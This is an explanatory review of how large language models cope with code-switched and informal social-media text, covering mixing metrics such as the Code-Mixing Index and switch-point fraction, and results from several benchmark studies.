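# How Well Large Language Models Handle Real Code-Switching and Informal Social-Media Text, Compared with Curated Benchmarks

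## What code-switching is and how tests of it are made

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one conversation, message or sentence. Some linguists use the term only for a change of language between sentences and call a change within a sentence code-mixing, but much of the literature treats the two as one, as Mazumder and Anil note in their survey of the field, *A Two-Way Street* (2026). People who share languages commonly code-switch in speech, in text messages and on social media, so large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have to handle it. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers, to measure how well the models do this, but much of the text in those benchmarks is tidier than what people type to each other.

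A writer can switch languages between sentences, within a sentence or within a word. *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text* (Das and Gambäck, 2014) gives examples of each in English and Bengali. One writer finishes an English sentence and starts the next in Bengali. Another switches mid-sentence: "dakho sune 2mar kharap lagte pare but it is true that u r confused" (the first half means "you might feel bad hearing this"). In "admirer der", an English noun takes a Bengali plural ending. In the campus Facebook groups that Das and Gambäck studied, about 60% of the Bengali–English mixing fell within sentences, 32% between them and 8% within words. An earlier study of Facebook users, which they cite, found nearly the opposite, with 59% between sentences and 33% within, so habits seem to differ a lot between communities.

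Research on language technology largely ignores the linguistic and social aspects of code-switching, according to *A Survey of Code-switching* by Doğruöz, Sitaram and colleagues (2021). It does rely heavily on one idea from linguistics, that one language, the matrix language, supplies the grammar of a clause and the other, the embedded language, supplies words or phrases within it. In "main code-mixing par research karta hoon" ("I do research on code-mixing"), Hindi is the matrix language because it provides the pronoun, the verb and the word order, while English provides two nouns. The scheme works less well on "I love Horlicks maar hierś niks", an example from the survey in which an English clause is followed by an Afrikaans one ("but there's nothing there") and neither language is embedded in the other. The survey adds that different methods of identifying the matrix language agree reliably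 only on sentences with simple insertions.

People switch for many reasons: to quote someone, to soften or sharpen a point, to mark themselves as members of a group, or because the word they want comes more easily in the other language. They switch less in formal public settings. Doğruöz and colleagues describe a study of a British Asian television channel that found the least switching in the news, the most tightly scripted of the programmes. Chat and social media are at the unscripted end of the range.

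### What else varies in informal text

Formal writing contains little code-switching, as Pratapa, Bhat and colleagues (2018) point out in *Language Modeling for Code-Mixing*. Large collections of mixed text therefore come mainly from social media and chat, and they reflect how people write there.

Hindi has its own script, Devanagari, but many people type it in Latin letters, which makes it easier to move in and out of English. This romanised Hindi has no official standard, so writers spell words as they sound, as Aguilar, Kar and Solorio (2020) explain in *LinCE*. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021) examines ten Hindi–English datasets, and in its examples the common word for "not" appears as "nahi", "nai", "nae", "nhi" and "ni". English spelling varies too. One example, "laufed first u hav to correct ur english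 baad me sochna use", contains a misspelling, several shortened words and a switch into Hindi ("think about it later").

Slang and missing context add further difficulty. Another of their examples is the line "3 kam padey they", roughly "three weren't enough". An outside reader can't tell what there were three of, though the recipient presumably could.

Such text slows people down too. In *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models*, Kodali, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked Hindi-speaking students to rate the acceptability of mixed sentences. The students spent an average of 91 seconds on each tweet and 30 seconds on each machine-made sentence. The researchers had deliberately damaged some of the tweets, and some posts were very long, so informality probably explains only part of the gap. Kodali and colleagues warn that a model may do badly on mixed tweets because of the mixing or because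 of the way people write on social media. A single score on tweets cannot separate these causes. Separating them requires a matched control, which is a version of the same item with one feature changed, such as the script.

### Measuring how much a text mixes

Das and Gambäck introduced the Code-Mixing Index (CMI) so that researchers could compare one collection with another. It leaves out names, abbreviations, emoticons and anything else that belongs to no particular language. For the remaining words,

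CMI = 100 × (1 − words in the largest language ÷ words that belong to any language)

A message in one language scores 0 and an even split between two languages scores 50. Word order makes no difference to CMI, which is why many researchers also report the switch-point fraction, which Pratapa and colleagues define as

Switch-point fraction = places where the language changes ÷ places where one word meets the next

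Take the message "yaar meeting cancel ho gayi so I'm free now", or "mate, the meeting's been cancelled so I'm free now".

| yaar | meeting | cancel | ho | gayi | so | I'm | free | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | English | English | Hindi | Hindi | English | English | English | English |

With 3 Hindi words and 6 English ones, the CMI is 100 × (1 − 6 ÷ 9) = 33.3. The language changes after "yaar", after "cancel" and after "gayi". Nine words have eight boundaries between them, so the switch-point fraction is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375.

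One message can have a higher CMI than another but a lower switch-point fraction. "It is painful je khelata harlam" ("it is painful that we lost the match"), an example from *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017), has three English words followed by three Bengali ones. Its CMI is 50, well above that of the message about the meeting, but it switches language at only one of the five points between words, so its switch-point fraction is 0.2. *CoVoSwitch* (2024) reports the same pattern of relatively high CMI and relatively low switch-point fraction for a whole dataset, which was built by replacing entire spoken phrases instead of single words.

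Both measures also depend on how each word's language is labelled. If an annotator decides that "meeting" and "cancel" are now borrowed Hindi words, the message has 5 Hindi words and 4 English ones, its CMI rises to 44.4, and its switch-point fraction drops to 0.125. That decision would be defensible, since linguists can analyse most single-word insertions as borrowings. Automatic labelling doesn't solve the problem. Srivastava and Singh ran five language identifiers on mixed text and got different labels, and so different scores. People don't always agree either. Three bilingual raters judged how mixed an entirely Hindi sentence was, on a scale of 0 to 10, and gave it 0, 1 and 9.

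Papers also use "CMI" for more than one formula, so their scores are comparable only if the formulas match. Pratapa and colleagues add the number of switches to the count of words outside the largest language, which would double the example message's score from 33.3 to 66.7. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of African speech, keeps the original formula, while *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) uses a version that counts switches. *GLUECoS* (Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues, 2020) lists values as high as 149.95, which the original formula cannot produce.

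The most serious limit of both measures is that they don't reflect whether a person would write the sentence. "Gayi now free yaar ho meeting so cancel I'm" is gibberish, but it has the same nine words as before, with Hindi and English in the same positions, so its CMI is still 33.3 and its switch-point fraction is still 0.375. Srivastava and Singh made the same point by shuffling sentences from real datasets. Kodali and colleagues then checked it on 16,642 Hindi–English sentences, each rated for acceptability from 1 to 5 by three people. The strongest correlation they found between any mixing measure and the ratings was only −0.2, for the number of switches in machine-made sentences. For tweets, the correlations were close to zero. Real and machine-written chats can also have equal CMI, so matching synthetic text to real text on CMI is weak evidence that the two are alike.

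### Where test items come from

Test items come from four sources, and many benchmarks draw on more than one.

Natural text is what people wrote for their own purposes, such as tweets, Facebook comments or WhatsApp messages. It has the spelling, slang and missing context described above. Somebody has to label every item with the correct answer, and there is usually no equivalent English version to compare it with.

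Elicited text is text that people write in their own words at a researcher's request. GLUECoS, an early benchmark with six tasks in English–Hindi and English–Spanish, includes crowd-sourced questions about articles and images. People worded these questions themselves but did not need the answers.

People can also rewrite existing text. One of the Hindi–English grammar corpora in GLUECoS exists in two versions, one with the Hindi in Latin letters and one in which annotators converted it to Devanagari by hand. Khanuja and colleagues used the Devanagari version, which keeps the same words but removes the difficulty of handling Hindi in Latin letters.

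Synthetic text comes from a program or a language model, usually by mixing a sentence with its own translation. Yang and Chai (2025), in *CodeMixBench*, show how this works at scale. Their benchmark covers 18 languages and pools 30 datasets that they collected from earlier research with 22 that they synthesised. For the synthetic part they began with established English tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and truthfulness, along with a set of translated talks, and obtained translations where none existed. They then instructed the model GPT-4 Turbo to swap words or phrases between the two versions at points where the grammar of both languages lines up. Three filters followed:

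- a minimum amount of mixing and switching;
- a minimum similarity in meaning (0.8 on a scale to 1) between the mixed sentence and its sources;
- a grade from GPT-4 Turbo for naturalness, coherence and readability, with any item that got the lowest mark on any of the three thrown out.

The main advantage of this method is that the correct answers carry over from the English original, so scores can be compared with those in English. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 85.6% in English, 82.1% in Hindi–English and 70.8% in Tamil–English. This comparison is inexact because the English questions were a random sample from the original test, not a one-for-one match with the code-switched questions.

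The weakness of these synthetic tests is realism. An exam question with some words replaced still has standard spelling and all the context it needs. Yang and Chai also used GPT-4 Turbo to write and grade the items, then included it among the models they tested, so their naturalness filter reflects what that model rates as natural. Mazumder and Anil conclude that researchers have no trustworthy score for filtering synthetic mixed text. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, a survey of 327 studies by Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025), cites human evaluations that found only 60–65% of such text acceptable. At least some older generators also switch languages too often. Pratapa and colleagues produced every English–Spanish combination that one grammatical theory allowed, and their sentences had an average switch-point fraction of 0.35, compared with about 0.105 in real tweets.

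Natural text can still be curated, though. LinCE brings together ten existing corpora in four language pairs, nearly all of them from social media. In its Spanish–English corpus for finding names, 17,466 of 67,223 tweets contain a switch, or about 26%. In its Spanish–English sentiment corpus the figure is 18,196 of 18,789, or 97%, because the organisers of the original competition had reduced the number of single-language posts. The tweets are real, but an ordinary feed would have a smaller share of mixed ones. Kodali and colleagues collected their tweets by searching for phrases that already contained a switch, such as "i wish ki", and then removed abusive posts and any with a third language. These steps make sense for studying mixing, but they remove part of what a working system would have to handle, including detecting whether a message is mixed at all. Leaving out single-language messages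 can also change the statistics a lot. In one of Das and Gambäck's Facebook collections, the average CMI was 24.5 over the mixed messages and 5.2 over all of them.

### How researchers score models

Two testing methods are common. In zero-shot testing, the model gets instructions and the test item, with no worked examples and no extra training on the task. This resembles how most people use a chatbot, but a model can score low for reasons other than poor understanding. Yang and Chai found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and two other models did much better on mixed-language mathematics when given one worked example, because without it they had failed to give their answers in the required format.

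The alternative is fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task before the test. Many studies report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. If a model flags ten messages as abusive, six of them correctly, and misses six other abusive messages, then 60% of its flags are right, it has found 50% of the abuse, and its F1 is 54.5 (the harmonic mean of the two). When there are several classes, macro F1 weights them all equally and weighted F1 gives larger classes more weight, so failing on a rare class lowers weighted F1 less.

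Fine-tuned scores need particular care, because the training and test items normally come from the same collection. Aguilar and colleagues even re-divided nine of their ten corpora so that the training and test portions would have similar labels and similar lengths. This makes comparisons between models fair, but a high score then shows how well a model does on text like its training data, and text from elsewhere may be different. Pratapa and colleagues had two sets of English–Spanish tweets, collected three years apart, and the average CMI of one was more than twice that of the other, largely because one set had kept its single-language tweets. If two sets of tweets can differ that much, messages in a family's WhatsApp group or questions to a health service may differ more. The only way to find out whether a score on one kind of text predicts performance on another is to test the same models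 on both.

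## Foreign words inserted into standard English tests

A controlled way to measure the cost of mixing is to take questions with known answers, change the language of some words and leave everything else alone. Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, did this to three established benchmarks:

- Belebele, a reading test with short passages and multiple-choice questions, where they mixed both the passage and the question;
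- MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, where they mixed the question;
- XNLI, a test of natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Here they mixed both sentences.

All three exist in several languages, so for each English item the researchers also had the same item in Arabic, German, French and Chinese.

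### How the words are replaced

In the main method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, replaces nouns in two steps. Suppose the English sentence is "The teacher gave the students a list of books for the summer" and its French translation is "Le professeur a donné aux élèves une liste de livres pour l'été".

1. Claude marks every noun that could be switched: "The ###### gave the ###### a ###### of ###### for the ######."
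2. Claude fills each gap with the matching word from the translation: "The professeur gave the élèves a liste of livres for the été."

The instructions require Claude to leave nouns in common expressions alone, adjust word endings where needed and follow two linguistic theories. Under the first, matrix-language theory, the sentence keeps its English grammar. Under the second, the equivalence constraint, people switch languages only where the word order of the two languages matches. English and French both put "the" before its noun, for instance, so switching between "the" and the noun is acceptable.

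Mohamed and colleagues also tried three variations. In the first, they replaced about 20% of the words at random, ignoring grammar. In the second, they inserted English nouns into the Arabic, German, French or Chinese version. In the third, they inserted nouns from two or four other languages into a single English question.

Their checks on the mixed text were fairly light. Bilingual raters compared pairs of sentences, one by Claude and one by GPT-4o, and judged Claude's more natural between 52% and 62% of the time, depending on the language. That was a reason to use Claude, but it doesn't show that either model wrote as a bilingual person would. Bilingual people also didn't answer the mixed questions, so there is no human score to compare with the models', and no direct check that the right answers were still right after the replacements.

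### What the inserted words cost

The researchers tested eight models whose weights anyone can download: three sizes of Meta's Llama (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), three of Alibaba's Qwen (3, 7 and 72 billion), Mistral 7B, and ALLaM 7B, which specialises in Arabic. All were released in 2024 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Every model lost accuracy with every inserted language. Llama 3B answered 54% of the items correctly in English, 47% with Arabic, German or French nouns, and 50% with Chinese ones. Across all 32 combinations of model and language, the losses ranged from 3 to 11 percentage points and averaged 5.6.

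Those losses are larger than they look, because guessing scores 25% on four-option questions and 33% on three-option ones. Llama 3B's seven-point drop is between a quarter and a third of its margin over guessing. The two largest models lost only 3 or 4 points, about a tenth of their margin. Today's models may lose even less, but these results aren't enough to confirm it.

Losses did not increase with a language's distance from English, contrary to what Mohamed and colleagues had expected. Averaged over the eight models, Arabic nouns lowered scores by 6.9 points, German by 5.6, French by 5.0 and Chinese by 4.9. Chinese caused the smallest drop, although it is at least as far from English as German is and has a different script. Mixing in more languages didn't reliably lower scores further either. Llama 70B scored 77% on MMLU in English, 72% with a blend of Arabic and Chinese nouns, 70% with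 French and German, and 70% with all four. This makes some sense, since the number of replaced nouns should be about the same however many languages they come from.

They had also expected random replacement to do more harm than grammatical replacement. It lowered scores by 5.0 points on average, slightly less than replacing nouns did, although a later study of satirical sentences found random replacement the most damaging method. Mohamed and colleagues infer that the models have trouble with any disruption of English text, whether or not it follows the rules of bilingual grammar. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because random replacement often hits words like "the" and "of", which a reader can do without, while the noun method removes the words that carry the topic. The two methods may also replace different shares of the text. Grammatical placement could therefore have a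 benefit that the averages don't show.

### Why inserted English often helps

Inserting English nouns into the other four languages instead raised the score in 24 of the 32 combinations, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in one, by one point. Much of this asymmetry between the two directions comes from the choice of baseline, as the Arabic results show, although Mohamed and colleagues describe it as a structural imbalance in how models process mixed text.

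| Model | All English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | All Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54% | 47% | 45% | 37% |
| Qwen 3B | 56% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| ALLaM 7B | 58% | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% | 48% | 35% |
| Qwen 7B | 61% | 52% | 52% | 47% |
| Llama 8B | 59% | 48% | 44% | 38% |
| Llama 70B | 70% | 66% | 66% | 61% |
| Qwen 72B | 69% | 65% | 66% | 63% |

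Every model scores lower on both kinds of mixed text than on English, but higher than on Arabic, and its two mixed-text scores are close to each other. Arabic nouns in English text count as a loss and English nouns in Arabic text as a gain because the first is compared with English, the models' best language, and the second with Arabic, a weaker one.

A model can benefit from the English words without any skill at code-switching. If "cell", "membrane" and "protein" appear in English in an Arabic biology question, a model with poor Arabic can work out the topic from those three words and often choose a sensible answer. The size of the gains fits this explanation. Mistral 7B, which scored only 35% in Arabic, gained 13 points from the English nouns, while ALLaM, the Arabic specialist, gained one point.

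Difficulty with foreign vocabulary can't fully explain the lower scores, because the two largest models scored about as well in German and French as in English. Qwen 72B scored 69% in English and 68% in French, but only 65% on English text with French nouns. Llama 70B also did slightly worse on English with German or French nouns than on German or French alone. These gaps of one to three points are the study's best evidence that mixing languages itself lowers scores. However, faulty replacements could produce gaps of that size, and inserting English nouns into French text did not lower Qwen 72B's score.

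### What prompting and fine-tuning recovered

Mohamed and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one was an instruction before each item that began "You are an expert in understanding code-switched text" and then specified the languages and the answer format.

Scores rose in some cases and fell in others. Qwen 72B gained 5 to 7 points and reached 70% to 72%, above its English score of 69%. Llama 70B fell from 66% to 53% on English with Arabic nouns, and from 67% to 50% with Chinese ones. Llama 3B dropped to between 31% and 34%, not far above guessing.

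A warning about mixed languages probably wouldn't by itself make mixed text easier than plain English. The instruction probably also changed how the models answered, for example by telling them to pick a letter. The two effects can't be separated because the English items were run without an equivalent instruction. The experiment therefore shows that these models are sensitive to the wording of instructions, but it provides little evidence about whether warning them about code-switching helps.

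The other remedy was fine-tuning, which the researchers tried on Llama 8B. They took long English sentences from TED talk transcripts, had Claude make mixed versions with the noun method, and trained the model on about 14,600 examples. The model was trained to produce the mixed sentence from the English one and its translation, not to answer questions. Accuracy then rose by 4 points on English with Arabic nouns, after an original drop of 11, and by 3 points with French nouns, after a drop of 7. In the conference version, published in July 2026, Mohamed and colleagues call the gains from fine-tuning "modest but reliable".

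Encouragingly, training the model to write mixed sentences also improved its answers to mixed questions. But Claude generated both the training sentences and the test items using the same method. The gain may come partly from familiarity with Claude's way of replacing nouns, and it may not extend to messages people write.

### How people's own mixing differs

Each English item is a matched control for its mixed version, so any loss of accuracy must come from the inserted words or from mistakes made while inserting them. The design's weakness is that few bilinguals write this way.

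In the sentence about the teacher, 9 of the 11 points between words are switches, a switch-point fraction of 0.82. A sentence with fewer nouns would have a lower fraction, but the fraction in real conversation is far lower still. *Re-evaluating the Word Token for Bilingual Speech Processing* (Pattichis, LaCasse and Torres Cacoullos, 2026) analysed ten recordings of Spanish–English bilinguals in New Mexico, totalling about 78,000 words. The speakers changed language at only 1% to 6% of the points between words, or up to 7% when single inserted words are counted. In a larger count from the same community, 88% of switches between longer stretches came at a natural break in speech, such as the end of a phrase, a sentence or a speaker's turn.

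Switching rates are low in tweets as well as in speech. Higdon, Pagliai and Liu (2025), in *Predictability Effects of Spanish-English Code-Switching*, compared two collections of conversation with the tweets in LinCE and found switches at roughly 2% to 3% of adjacent word pairs. These averages include stretches in one language, which lowers them, but even the rate of about 10% in Pratapa and colleagues' tweets is far below 82%.

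People do insert single nouns, as when one of the New Mexico speakers said "con la flashlight en una mano" ("with the flashlight in one hand"). But Pattichis and colleagues report that people in that community put English nouns into Spanish more readily than the reverse. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) likewise treats English technical terms in a native-language sentence as realistic bilingual usage. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, native speakers rated mixed text as more natural when the matrix language was the other language rather than English.

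Foreign nouns in English sentences, which hurt the models, are probably less common than English nouns in sentences in another language, which often helped. The second kind of mixing is closer to what many bilinguals do, but they may still get worse answers than people who write in English. On these tests, Mistral 7B scored 48% in Arabic with English nouns, compared with 35% in Arabic alone and 57% in English.

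Real mixing also includes much that noun replacement leaves out. Higdon and colleagues found that interjections were the words most strongly associated with a switch, and that people often switch just before a conjunction, as in the tweet "how funny que I'm sitting there", where only "que" ("that") is in Spanish. People also switch languages for whole clauses. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that more complex switching might cause larger losses. Their test items mix languages more densely than real messages do, but in simpler ways, so it's unclear whether 5.6 points is too high or too low an estimate for real messages.

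*Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (Sterner and Teufel, 2025) directly tests whether models know how bilinguals mix languages, which is a different ability from coping with replaced words. Sterner and Teufel took mixed sentences that people had produced, mostly tweets, and made a second version of each by translating a word next to the switch. One German–English tweet reads "And I said maybe etwas leiser singen, sonst ruf ich die Polizei" ("...sing a bit more quietly, or I'll call the police"). The altered version has "maybe a little leiser singen". Both versions have one switch and the same meaning, and the test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the one that a person wrote.

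Bilingual participants picked the original about 75% to 88% of the time, depending on the language pair and the person. On German–English, where guessing would give 50%, the Llama models ranged from 62.9% for the smallest to 74.8% for the largest (405 billion parameters). On Chinese–English, the Llama models did poorly regardless of size, and so did the other models. Yet in the question-answering tests, inserting Chinese nouns had hurt performance the least. The comparison is loose because the Chinese–English sentences came from recorded speech rather than exam questions. But it suggests that a model can answer questions containing inserted Chinese words without having learned how Chinese–English bilinguals combine the languages, so *Lost in the Mix* is best read as a measure of how well models tolerate replaced words.

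### Inference questions split between two languages

*Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, September 2026) appears to contradict the finding that mixing languages lowers accuracy. It found that some models did as well or better when a question used two languages.

Their task is similar to XNLI, but the sentences come from logical templates built on words such as "all", "some" and "no". An item might state that all dentists are doctors and ask whether it follows that no dentists are doctors (the second sentence contradicts the first). The researchers machine-translated the English items into Arabic, German, French, Hindi and Swahili. In the code-switched condition, the first sentence is in one language and the second in another. No single sentence mixes languages, so this tests whether a model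 can connect statements across languages, which is quite different from reading a mixed message.

Six models were tested on 1,000 items for each language pair. The three possible answers were equally common, so guessing would score 33.3%. Gemma-7B, a Google model, showed the most striking improvement, scoring 17% when both sentences were in English and 24.8% to 43.2% when the languages differed.

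Most of the other scores were close to chance. All 60 of the mixed-language scores for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-7B fell between 29.0% and 34.3%. With 1,000 items, pure guessing would usually score between 30% and 36%, so differences within that range mean very little. A model could also score near 33% without guessing. Answering "entailment" every time gives exactly 33.3%, and handling one type of item well while failing on the rest might give the same score. Readers would need a breakdown by answer to distinguish these possibilities.

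Scores like these show that a model can't do the task reliably in the form given, but not that mixing is harmless, because a model already at the level of guessing has almost no accuracy to lose. An apparent gain is no more informative when the model starts below chance, as Gemma did. A score of 17% is much too low to be bad luck, so the model either chose wrong answers more often than chance or gave replies that the researchers couldn't interpret and counted as wrong. Anything that disrupted those patterns, including a change of language, would push the score up towards 33% without any better reasoning.

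Gemma's highest mixed scores are too far above 33% for that explanation alone to account for them. A shortcut, such as answering "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "no", could still produce them. Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest several other possible causes, including translations that simplify the wording and differences in which answers a model tends to give. They also warn that machine translation can alter a quantifier or a negation, which may change the correct answer. They present the mixed-language condition as a way to expose inconsistent behaviour, and don't claim that it improves reasoning.

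Only Fanar-9B, a model developed with a focus on Arabic, scored well above chance throughout, so it is the only model here whose accuracy could fall much. It scored 65% when both sentences were in English, and between 43.2% and 60.6% in the ten pairings of English with another language. Its highest score was 67.0%, for a German sentence followed by a French one, but that is too close to 65% to count as an improvement. The drops with English pairings agree with the losses in *Lost in the Mix*. In both cases the cause is unclear, because a question that is half in Swahili may be harder due to the switch or due to the model being weaker in Swahili.

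## Factual questions in sixteen mixed-language versions

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues built CodeMixQA, a test set of open questions about obscure facts, for *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (January 2026). A model can gain points by guessing on a multiple-choice test but almost never on questions like these, so its score mostly reflects what it knows and can retrieve.

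One of its 1,000 source questions is "From which university did David Hibbett receive his Bachelor of Arts degree?" The questions come from *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which selected them from a larger OpenAI collection after removing near-duplicates, questions with doubtful answers, and questions that several leading models all got right. Models have to answer from memory, without a search tool, and the best one Haas and colleagues tested scored only 55.6 out of 100.

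### How GPT-5.2 mixed the questions

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote four mixed versions of every question in each of 12 languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia. It also converted the Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu questions to Latin letters. Counting those separately gives 16 language versions and 64,000 questions.

The four methods differ in the instructions to GPT-5.2. One source question asks for the name of the kibbutz where the singer Simon Le Bon lived in 1978. In romanised Hindi, the methods gave these results:

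- random switching, with an instruction to force switches in: "jis kibbutz par lived tha", where an English verb form sits inside a Hindi clause;
- selective switching, with an instruction to mix naturally: the same clause with a Hindi verb, "jis kibbutz par rehta tha";
- English grammar: "What is the naam of the kibbutz", followed by a clause that ends "live kiya tha on";
- the other language's grammar: "1978 mein Simon Le Bon jis kibbutz par rehta tha, uska naam kya hai?"

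The last version reads well, but its only non-Hindi words are "kibbutz" and the singer's name. Some items contain no real mixing. For a question about when the song "My Name" entered the Billboard Hot 100, three of the four Spanish versions are the same sentence, entirely in Spanish except for the names of the song and the chart. One Chinese item for the English-grammar condition is the original English question. Most of the set, however, switches languages too often. In most combinations of language and method, at least a quarter of word boundaries are switches, compared with about a tenth in the tweets that Pratapa and colleagues studied.

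Other items are faulty. One romanised Urdu item is not a question but GPT-5.2's refusal to identify a linguist's wife because she might be a private individual. The Urdu rater also found items in which GPT-5.2 had answered the question instead of rewriting it in mixed language. The refusal could lower scores because it can't be answered, and the items that contain their own answers could raise them.

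### How natural the questions sounded

Raters, nearly all of them native speakers, judged 100 questions per language in all four versions, without knowing which method had produced each version. They scored each version from 1 to 5 for naturalness and for how well it kept the original meaning. Nine of the 12 languages had only one rater, so agreement between raters can't be measured for those languages.

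Questions with the other language's grammar averaged 3.88 for naturalness and questions with English grammar 2.99, with random and selective switching in between. Questions with the other language's grammar scored higher than those with English grammar in all 16 language versions, which partly makes up for the small number of raters. The Spanish rater thought naturalness depended less on the amount of mixing than on whether one language organised the whole clause. "Contra quién did" ("against whom did"), which follows Spanish words with an English auxiliary verb, sounded wrong. The French raters objected to switches on single articles, prepositions and pronouns, which French–English bilinguals rarely make.

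High ratings don't always mean natural mixing. The all-Spanish question about the song got 5 out of 5 each time it appeared. For Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, the versions with that language's grammar contained much less mixing than those with English grammar, so part of their advantage may come from being closer to ordinary single-language sentences.

### How much accuracy the models lost

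Winata and colleagues tested 11 models. Qwen3-30B-A3B judged whether each answer was correct, so answers did not have to match the reference word for word. It was also one of the models tested, but its verdicts agreed closely with those of GPT-4.1. The scores are a kind of F1 that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those the model attempted. If a model attempts every question, its score equals plain accuracy.

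The average loss was about 11% of the English score, though the figure depends on how one averages. The mean score fell from 16.9 in English to 14.6 on the mixed questions, a drop of 2.3 points or 13.5%, while the models' separate percentage losses average about 12%. GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the group, fell from 40.1 to 36.8, or 8%. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model, lost 26%. Qwen3 4B lost almost nothing, but its English score was only 8.4, which left little room for a drop.

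Faulty questions probably don't explain the whole drop in scores. The Korean and Chinese raters gave every method an average of at least 4.96 out of 5 for preserving meaning, yet GPT-4.1 scored about 4 points lower on those questions than in English. Changed names may be part of the problem. In one French version, GPT-5.2 turned the Museum of Australian Photography into the "Musée of Australian Photography". An obscure fact learned from English text may be harder for a model to retrieve when the name has changed.

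The models that write out their reasoning did so in English, even when most of the question was in another language. Winata and colleagues had GPT-OSS 120B look for errors in the reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it found more unsupported claims, unjustified conclusions and ambiguous facts when the question mixed languages. This is consistent with Qwen3 misreading the question at the start, but GPT-OSS 120B's judgment is questionable because its own score fell by a fifth on mixed questions.

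Winata and colleagues also conclude that denser mixing went with better robustness, but they give no correlation coefficient, and the differences are small. The English-grammar questions had the highest average density and the highest average score, 14.9, but the other three methods all scored within about half a point of that. The English-grammar questions also contain more English, which could help by itself. Density doesn't reliably help across languages either. GPT-4.1 did worst on Toba Batak questions, which are among the most densely mixed.

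The other conclusion is that naturalness and accuracy involve a trade-off, because English grammar sounded the least natural but gave the best scores. The finding on naturalness is fairly well supported. The accuracy advantage is 14.9 against 14.4, and almost all of it comes from the two GPT-OSS models. Across the other nine models, English grammar's average advantage is less than a tenth of a point, and Llama 3.3 70B did better with the other language's grammar (17.7 against 16.4).

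Changing the script had no consistent effect. GPT-4.1 scored almost the same in both scripts for all four Indian languages. GPT-OSS 20B fell from 19.2 to 11.7 on Marathi in Latin letters, while Gemma3 12B improved slightly on three of the four languages. But GPT-5.2 produced the romanised text, so this is a weaker test than one using messages people typed themselves. The Hindi results also show a limit of the naturalness ratings, since the rater scored Devanagari slightly higher but pointed out that people chatting informally mostly write mixed Hindi in Latin letters.

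### Whether a model treats a mixed question as English

*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, June 2026) uses 955 of the source questions, in nine of the languages, to study how models represent text internally. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Averaging the hidden states of a question's tokens gives one list for the whole question, which researchers can compare with the list for another version of it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

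Each mixed question has an English original, and Park and colleagues had another model translate that original fully into the other language. They then defined

Anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other-language version

Suppose a Korean–English question has a similarity of 0.96 to its English version and 0.94 to its Korean version. Its anchor bias is +0.02, so it is slightly closer to the English. A negative value would mean it was closer to the Korean.

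Even unrelated questions can have a similarity of 0.9 or more, so Park and colleagues correct these raw numbers by subtracting that background level and dividing the result by 1 minus the background. With a background of 0.90, the similarity to English becomes (0.96 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0.6, the similarity to Korean becomes 0.4, and the corrected anchor bias is +0.2. They report the average over the upper half of a model's layers.

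Across ten models, the average was +0.246 for questions with English grammar and −0.320 for those with the other language's grammar. At first sight, the models seem to place a mixed question near the language that supplies its grammar. In their ICML 2026 slides, *Code-Switching Reveals Anchor Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and Lee wrote that the bias follows a question's grammar "rather than its lexical mix".

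The tests in the full paper support a weaker claim. In one, the researchers put English words into Korean word order and Korean words into English word order. The anchor bias stayed strongly positive for English words in Korean order (+0.65, compared with +1.00 for normal English) and strongly negative for Korean words in English order (−0.88, compared with −1.00 for normal Korean). In this test, which language the question was closer to depended on the words, and their order changed only how much closer it was.

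The amount of English matters too. In the questions with English grammar, on average 59% of the tokens that belong to either language are English, compared with 40% in the others. When Park and colleagues kept only questions that were 45% to 55% English, the gap in anchor bias between the two kinds of grammar shrank by more than two thirds in both models they checked, though it didn't disappear. Script also has an effect. In a check of one model on 49 Hindi questions, the gap was more than three times as large in Latin letters as in Devanagari.

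### Choosing what to compare a mixed question with

The same ten models' average scores followed a clear order.

| Version of the question | Mean F1 | Compared with English | Compared with the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English | 14.8 | – | +8.1 |
| Mixed, English grammar | 11.3 | −3.5 | +4.6 |
| Mixed, other language's grammar | 8.7 | −6.1 | +2.0 |
| All in the other language | 6.7 | −8.1 | – |

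Models score lower on both kinds of mixed question than on English questions but, on average, higher than on questions entirely in the other language. Mohamed and colleagues found a similar pattern for Arabic with English nouns. Whether mixing "degrades" performance therefore depends on the baseline. English is the right baseline for testing whether a model can use all the knowledge it has shown. Hindi is the relevant baseline for someone who would otherwise write entirely in Hindi, and on these averages adding English to the question helps.

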